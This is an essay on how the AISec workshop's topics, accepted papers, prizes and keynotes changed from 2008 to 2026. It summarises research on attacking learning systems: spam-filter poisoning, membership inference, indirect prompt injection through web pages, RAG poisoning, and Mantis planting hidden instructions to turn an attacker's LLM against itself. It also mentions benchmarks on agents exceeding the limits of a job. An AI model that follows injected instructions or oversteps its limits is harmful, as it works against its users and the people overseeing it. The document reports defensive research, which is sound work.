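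The entries closest to fairness are the 2024 line on the safety and ethical issues of generative AI, which the organisers repeated in 2025, and "AI Ethics" in 2026. Both are much broader than fairness, since ethics also covers topics such as consent and responsibility for harm. A paper on fairness could go under either, but neither counts as the addition of fairness to AISec's list.

Organisers of other events did mention fairness or bias. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, which met in February 2023, listed fairness alongside accountability, transparency and interpretability. The Multi-Agent Security Workshop included the detection of bias. In a 2023 AISec paper, Luke Richards, Edward Raff and Cynthia Matuszek measured equality in machine learning defences, using speech recognition as their case study. AISec's reviewers were therefore willing to accept work on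 the subject, although no surviving call mentions it.

### New rules for papers, authors and reviewers

In 2026 the organisers began to accept benchmark papers alongside research, position and systematization-of-knowledge papers. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks or data that researchers use to compare systems. The organisers require the benchmark to be shared when the paper is submitted, and they reject benchmark papers without a working link. For other papers, they encourage sharing code and data but don't require it. The stricter rule is reasonable, because reviewers can't properly judge a benchmark from a description and other researchers can't use it if it isn't available.

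The new category also brings back some of the work on test sets, which the organisers had dropped from the topic list a year before. Authors had kept submitting benchmarks anyway. The 2025 workshop accepted LLM-CVX, a framework that measures how well LLMs can exploit publicly recorded software flaws.

The 2024, 2025 and 2026 calls no longer include the presentation-only papers and lightning talks of 2017, and the 2026 call requires every paper to be new, archival work. The organisers also changed the criteria for choosing papers for short talks from review scores and novelty to potential impact and significance for the AISec community. They extended the submission deadline by about two weeks in both 2024 and 2025 but marked the 2026 deadline as firm.

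Their other new rule requires every paper to include a paragraph on whether its authors used generative AI and how much, even if they used none. The paragraph goes after the references and appendices and does not count towards the page limit. Authors may use AI to write experimental code, generate data or help with the writing, within the limits ACM had already set. The organisers can reject a paper without review for leaving the paragraph out, but the call describes no way of checking whether a declaration is true.

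Reviewers must also declare any use of generative AI. The organisers were particularly worried about confidentiality, and warned that sharing any part of a submission with an AI tool may disclose unpublished work.

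## Accepted papers, prizes and keynotes compared with the calls

Some subjects appeared in AISec's programme before the call listed them, while others were in the call first. Adversarial learning was in the programme more than two years before the first surviving topic list that includes it. The organisers added AI agents to the call in 2025, but none of that year's accepted papers mentions agents in its title.

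### From position paper to listed topic

*POSH*, a generalized CAPTCHA by Waseem Daher and Ran Canetti, is the first paper dblp lists for the first workshop, in 2008. It fitted the call closely, since CAPTCHAs were one of that year's 15 topics. Most of the other papers also used AI as a tool, for instance to recognise worms, resist floods of network traffic or learn a user's security and privacy policies.

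Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues (2008), in *Open problems in the security of learning*, treated the learning system as the target. They expected attacks to grow more powerful as more applications relied on machine learning in places where someone wanted it to fail, and they proposed three lines of research:

- **Bounds on the attacker's influence.** If a spammer writes 1% of the messages a filter learns from, for example, a bound would give the largest share of legitimate mail that the filter could end up blocking.
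- **The value of different capabilities.** An attack's success depends on what the attacker knows and can change. A spammer who can add messages to the training data may do far more harm than one who can only reword advertisements, and a defender needs to know which of these abilities matters most.
- **Techniques for secure learning.** These are methods that keep working when an opponent supplies some of the data.

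AISec's organisers left all of this off their list, although the subject already had a name and a small research community. "Can machine learning be secure?", a 2006 paper by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, gave a taxonomy of attacks, some defences and a lower bound on the work an attacker must do. MLJ also had a special issue on the subject. Its call for papers used the term "adversarial learning", referred to a 2007 workshop and set a deadline of 31 March 2008, the same month in which Cipher posted the first AISec call.

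The subject next appeared in October 2010, when J. D. Tygar, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, gave an invited talk on adversarial machine learning at the workshop, seven months before Cipher posted the 2011 list. The session titles in dblp's *3rd AISec 2010* (2010) cover only wireless security, network security and position papers.

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) expanded the talk into *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper for the next workshop. They classified attacks by three properties. The first is influence, which is whether the attacker corrupts the training data or only probes the finished system. The second is the kind of damage, such as letting harmful items through, causing so many errors that the system becomes useless, or revealing private information, which their original taxonomy did not include. The third is how narrowly the attacker aims.

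They also described an attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam. The attacker sends emails containing a whole dictionary. Once the filter has been trained to treat these emails as spam, it finds ordinary words suspicious and blocks legitimate mail, which may lead the user to turn it off. In tests with 10,000 training messages, the attack was highly effective even when the attacker supplied only a small percentage of them.

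In this case the call clearly followed the research, but the same few people were involved throughout. Nelson and Rubinstein, the 2012 chairs, had co-written both the 2008 and 2011 papers.

In 2010 the workshop accepted papers on two smaller topics. One was about disguising the authorship of a text, and the other was about automated attacks through social networking sites. The organisers did not list disguised authorship in the call until after 2012, or social network attacks until 2017.

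Model confidentiality is a less certain case. Alexander Schlögl and Rainer Böhme used the phrase in the title of an *AISec'20* paper on running a company's model on a customer's device. They kept the commercially valuable parameters in the last layers of the network and placed only those layers in a protected area of the device, because a large model would not fit there. The organisers first listed the topic between 2018 and 2024, so either the paper or the listing could have come first.

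The organisers have kept CAPTCHAs on the list of topics, although none of the 105 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 mentions them in its title.

### What the session titles show

The table gives the sessions in order, with the number of papers in brackets. Two-part sessions count as one.

| Year | Sessions |
|---|---|
| 2008 | User-facing systems (2); position papers (2); reputation (1); network security (1); malware and network security (3) |
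| 2020 | Adversarial machine learning (4); malware detection (4); machine learning for security and privacy (3) |
| 2021 | Adversarial machine learning (5); machine learning for cybersecurity (10); privacy-preserving machine learning (2) |
| 2022 | Privacy-preserving machine learning (5); adversarial machine learning (5); machine learning for cybersecurity (4) |
| 2023 | Privacy-preserving machine learning (6); machine learning for cybersecurity (6); machine learning security (9) |
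| 2024 | Machine learning security (9); privacy-preserving machine learning (4); system security (5) |
| 2025 | AI/ML security and attacks (14); privacy, unlearning and incident reporting (10) |
| 2026 | AI for security and privacy (15); security and privacy of AI (24) |

The order of the sessions is weak evidence of their importance. Adversarial machine learning came first in 2021, but dblp's *14th AISec@CCS 2021* (2021) lists twice as many papers under cybersecurity. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for attacks on neural networks, led the adversarial session in 2020 and 2021 and was one of the three editors of the 2021 proceedings, so the order may reflect who was in charge.

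Privacy became more prominent in 2022. Three of the five privacy papers in ACM CCS's *AISec'22* (2022) are about membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This alone can be harmful if, for example, everyone in the data had the same disease. Mauro Conti and colleagues showed that an attacker could do this with about 60% accuracy on most of their datasets while seeing only the model's final answers, not its confidence in them. The surviving scope statements do not cover attacks of this kind until 2026, apart from a brief mention of leaks in 2016.

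Comparing the 24 papers on the security and privacy of AI in 2026 with the ten on cybersecurity in 2021 doesn't show that the balance has reversed, because the categories are too different. In 2023, three of the six papers under "machine learning for cybersecurity" were about attacking malware or phishing detectors or making them harder to fool, and the 2026 organisers might have placed those under the security of AI. In 2025, the session on "security and attacks" also included papers on phishing, suspicious logins and cryptocurrency fraud. The 2026 programme is the only one in the table that consistently separates protecting AI from using it for security.

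### Language models in the titles

Counting titles avoids these changing categories. The count below includes papers whose titles mention LLMs, language models, prompt injection, jailbreaks or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), even within a longer name such as "CyberLLMInstruct". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety restrictions. In RAG, a system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question.

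| Year | Accepted papers | Titles that match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 11 | 0 | 0% |
| 2021 | 17 | 0 | 0% |
| 2022 | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| 2023 | 21 | 1 | 5% |
| 2024 | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| 2025 | 24 | 10 | 42% |
| 2026 | 39 | 3 of the 4 honoured papers | – |

The 2026 figure cannot be compared with the others because the organisers selected the four honoured papers, which may differ from the other 35.

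The rise from 2023 to 2024 could easily be chance. If the five matching papers from those two years were spread at random among all 39 papers, 2023 would have one or none about one time in eight. The same calculation for 2023 and 2025 gives about one in 230. Papers are not random draws, so these odds are only a rough guide, but the change from 2023 to 2025 is too large to dismiss as chance.

In 2024, three of the four matching papers seem to use a language model as a tool, one to recognise botnets and another to guess the addresses of hidden pages on a website. Only one is about attacking a language model. In 2025, five of the ten matching papers are about prompt injection or jailbreaks, and another is about attacks on the software that loads documents for RAG.

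The increase in 2025 can't be due to the call, because the organisers hardly changed the topic list that year. ChatGPT had been public for more than two years by the 2025 deadline, and authors evidently didn't need a new topic in the call to start working on systems like it.

Counting by title misses some relevant work. *StackBERT*, a 2021 paper on analysing compiled programs, takes its name from BERT, an earlier language model, but does not match the rule. The rule also misses a 2025 study of how companies disclose vulnerabilities in AI products, many of which may contain LLMs. The count also gives a paper that uses an LLM for one step the same weight as one that is entirely about LLMs. It is better evidence of how often authors chose to mention LLMs in their titles than of how much they used them.

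### The prizes

The only matching paper of 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* by Sahar Abdelnabi, Kai Greshake and four colleagues, won that year's best paper award. It is about indirect prompt injection against applications in which an LLM reads outside material and can call other software. The attacker plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, instead of talking to the model directly. The model receives the page and the user's request together as text and may follow the page's instructions instead of the user's.

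They classified the possible threats using established principles of computer security, then tested attacks on applications they had built and on real systems such as Bing Chat. They concluded that an attacker could affect users remotely and cross important security boundaries. The tests showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would succeed in ordinary use.

The paper appeared online in February 2023, nine months before the workshop, and the first surviving AISec call to mention LLMs is from 2024. The award is good evidence that reviewers recognised the subject early, but weaker evidence of a trend, because the paper's co-author Mario Fritz also gave that year's keynote on LLMs.

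The next two prizes went to older subjects. In 2024 reviewers chose a paper by Maor Biton Dor and Yisroel Mirsky on extracting a copy of a model, which the call lists as model confidentiality. In 2025, when ten papers had LLM-related titles, *E-PhishGEN*, a paper by Luca Pajola and colleagues on detecting phishing emails, won. Phishing was on the 2008 list, and the workshop had accepted papers on it in 2010, 2022 and 2023. The topic can still involve new technology, since LLMs can both write phishing emails and help detect them.

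In 2026 AISec gave one award for each direction of research and named a runner-up in each. The award in AI for security went to the defence that uses prompt injection against attackers. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese had made the project public two years earlier, in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024). Their system, Mantis, sets up decoy services with deliberate weaknesses to attract an attacker's LLM. When Mantis detects an automated attack, it hides instructions in its replies that can make the LLM disrupt its own attack or open the attacker's computer to the defender. Mantis was effective more than 95% of the time in their experiments.

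The prize for the security of AI went to *PromptLeaks*, on data leakage in guardrails and automated jailbreak tools. One runner-up, *ScopeBench*, tests whether agents under pressure to reach a goal stay within the agreed limits of a security job. The other, *Trojan Hippo Bench*, is about attacks that persist in an agent's memory. Both runners-up are benchmarks, and the organisers' new category for such papers may have attracted them.

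The selection method also changed. From 2023 to 2025, reviewers chose the best paper from all submissions. In 2026, the chairs and the steering committee chose from the eight papers already picked for short talks. The 2026 prizes therefore reflect the organisers' priorities more, and the reviewers' less, than the earlier ones did.

### The keynotes

Invited talks changed subject sooner than the accepted papers. In 2023, two of the three keynotes were about the newest AI systems, while only one accepted paper was on LLMs. In a summary that AISec published, Mikel Rodriguez of Google DeepMind expected tool use, planning and memory, the abilities that now define agents, to widen the security risks of AI assistants. The third speaker, Carmela Troncoso, argued that decentralised machine learning gives less protection than its supporters expect.

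In 2024 two of the three keynotes were again about generative AI. Alina Oprea described an attack that poisons the documents an LLM looks up, and Lea Schönherr warned that established methods from adversarial machine learning do not transfer easily to generative models. If Schönherr is right, the work that falls under adversarial learning has changed considerably, even though the topic has stayed at the top of the call.

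Two of the three keynotes in 2025 were about agents. In one, Eugene Bagdasarian proposed using a language model to work out what an agent's current task requires and to write matching limits on its tools and data, which a separate program would enforce. Booking a trip, for example, needs different permissions from answering an email. In 2026 Boris Köpf presented a related approach, information-flow control, which labels data by how secret and trustworthy they are, tracks the labels while the agent works, and applies fixed rules about where the data may go. With these rules, text from an unknown website could not cause an agent to send out a private file, even if the text fooled the model.

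This lead is not surprising, because organisers can invite someone to talk about a new problem before there are many finished papers on it, as they did with Tygar in 2010. Keynotes are a useful early sign of what the organisers care about, but two or three speakers a year can't show what most researchers are doing.

### Can one workshop represent a field?

AISec is so small that a few authors can change its mix of topics. Five of the six papers in the 2023 privacy session had Edward Raff or Georgios Kaissis as a co-author. Without those five, privacy would have looked like a marginal subject that year.

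Authors also have more places to submit their papers. CCS itself added LAMPS, a workshop on large AI models, in 2024. NDSS's *Workshop on LLM Assisted Security and Trust Exploration (LAST-X) 2026 Accepted Papers* (2026) lists papers from a meeting devoted to LLMs in security, and Stanford (2026) lists sessions on prompt injection and on securing agents at an event in June. Such events may draw LLM papers away from AISec, in which case its titles understate the growth of the subject. They might also leave AISec with more papers on older applications. The organisers do not publish submissions by subject, so the size of either effect is hard to tell.

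The Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop, a close competitor held with an IEEE conference in May 2023, shows a similar pattern. It had a keynote on adversarial prompting and a panel on generative AI, but none of its ten accepted titles mentions a language model, and its call did not mention LLMs. This makes it less likely that the delay at AISec was peculiar to its organisers. However, the two workshops are not independent. They shared several reviewers, and eight of the nine security topics in the other workshop's call closely match entries on AISec's list.

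A count of papers on machine learning security by subject and year, across many venues, would be a better test. The nearest substitutes are narrower. Waseda University (2026) continues a list of papers on adversarial machine learning that Carlini began, using a program trained on the original 13,697 entries to find similar preprints. The program found 2,806 between mid-September 2025 and the start of September 2026. Even if all 24 AISec papers on the security and privacy of AI were among them, they would make up less than 1%. The list does not divide the papers by subject, and it includes anything the program rates at 40% or higher, so some entries may not belong.

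*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) surveys 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026. It found that 95% of the systems could work fully autonomously, but only 13% had guardrails and only 13% had any human review of their work. These figures suggest that researchers had neglected containment and human supervision, which supports the organisers' decision to ask for research on both in 2026. The survey can't show how much of the wider field had turned to agents, because it included only papers about them.
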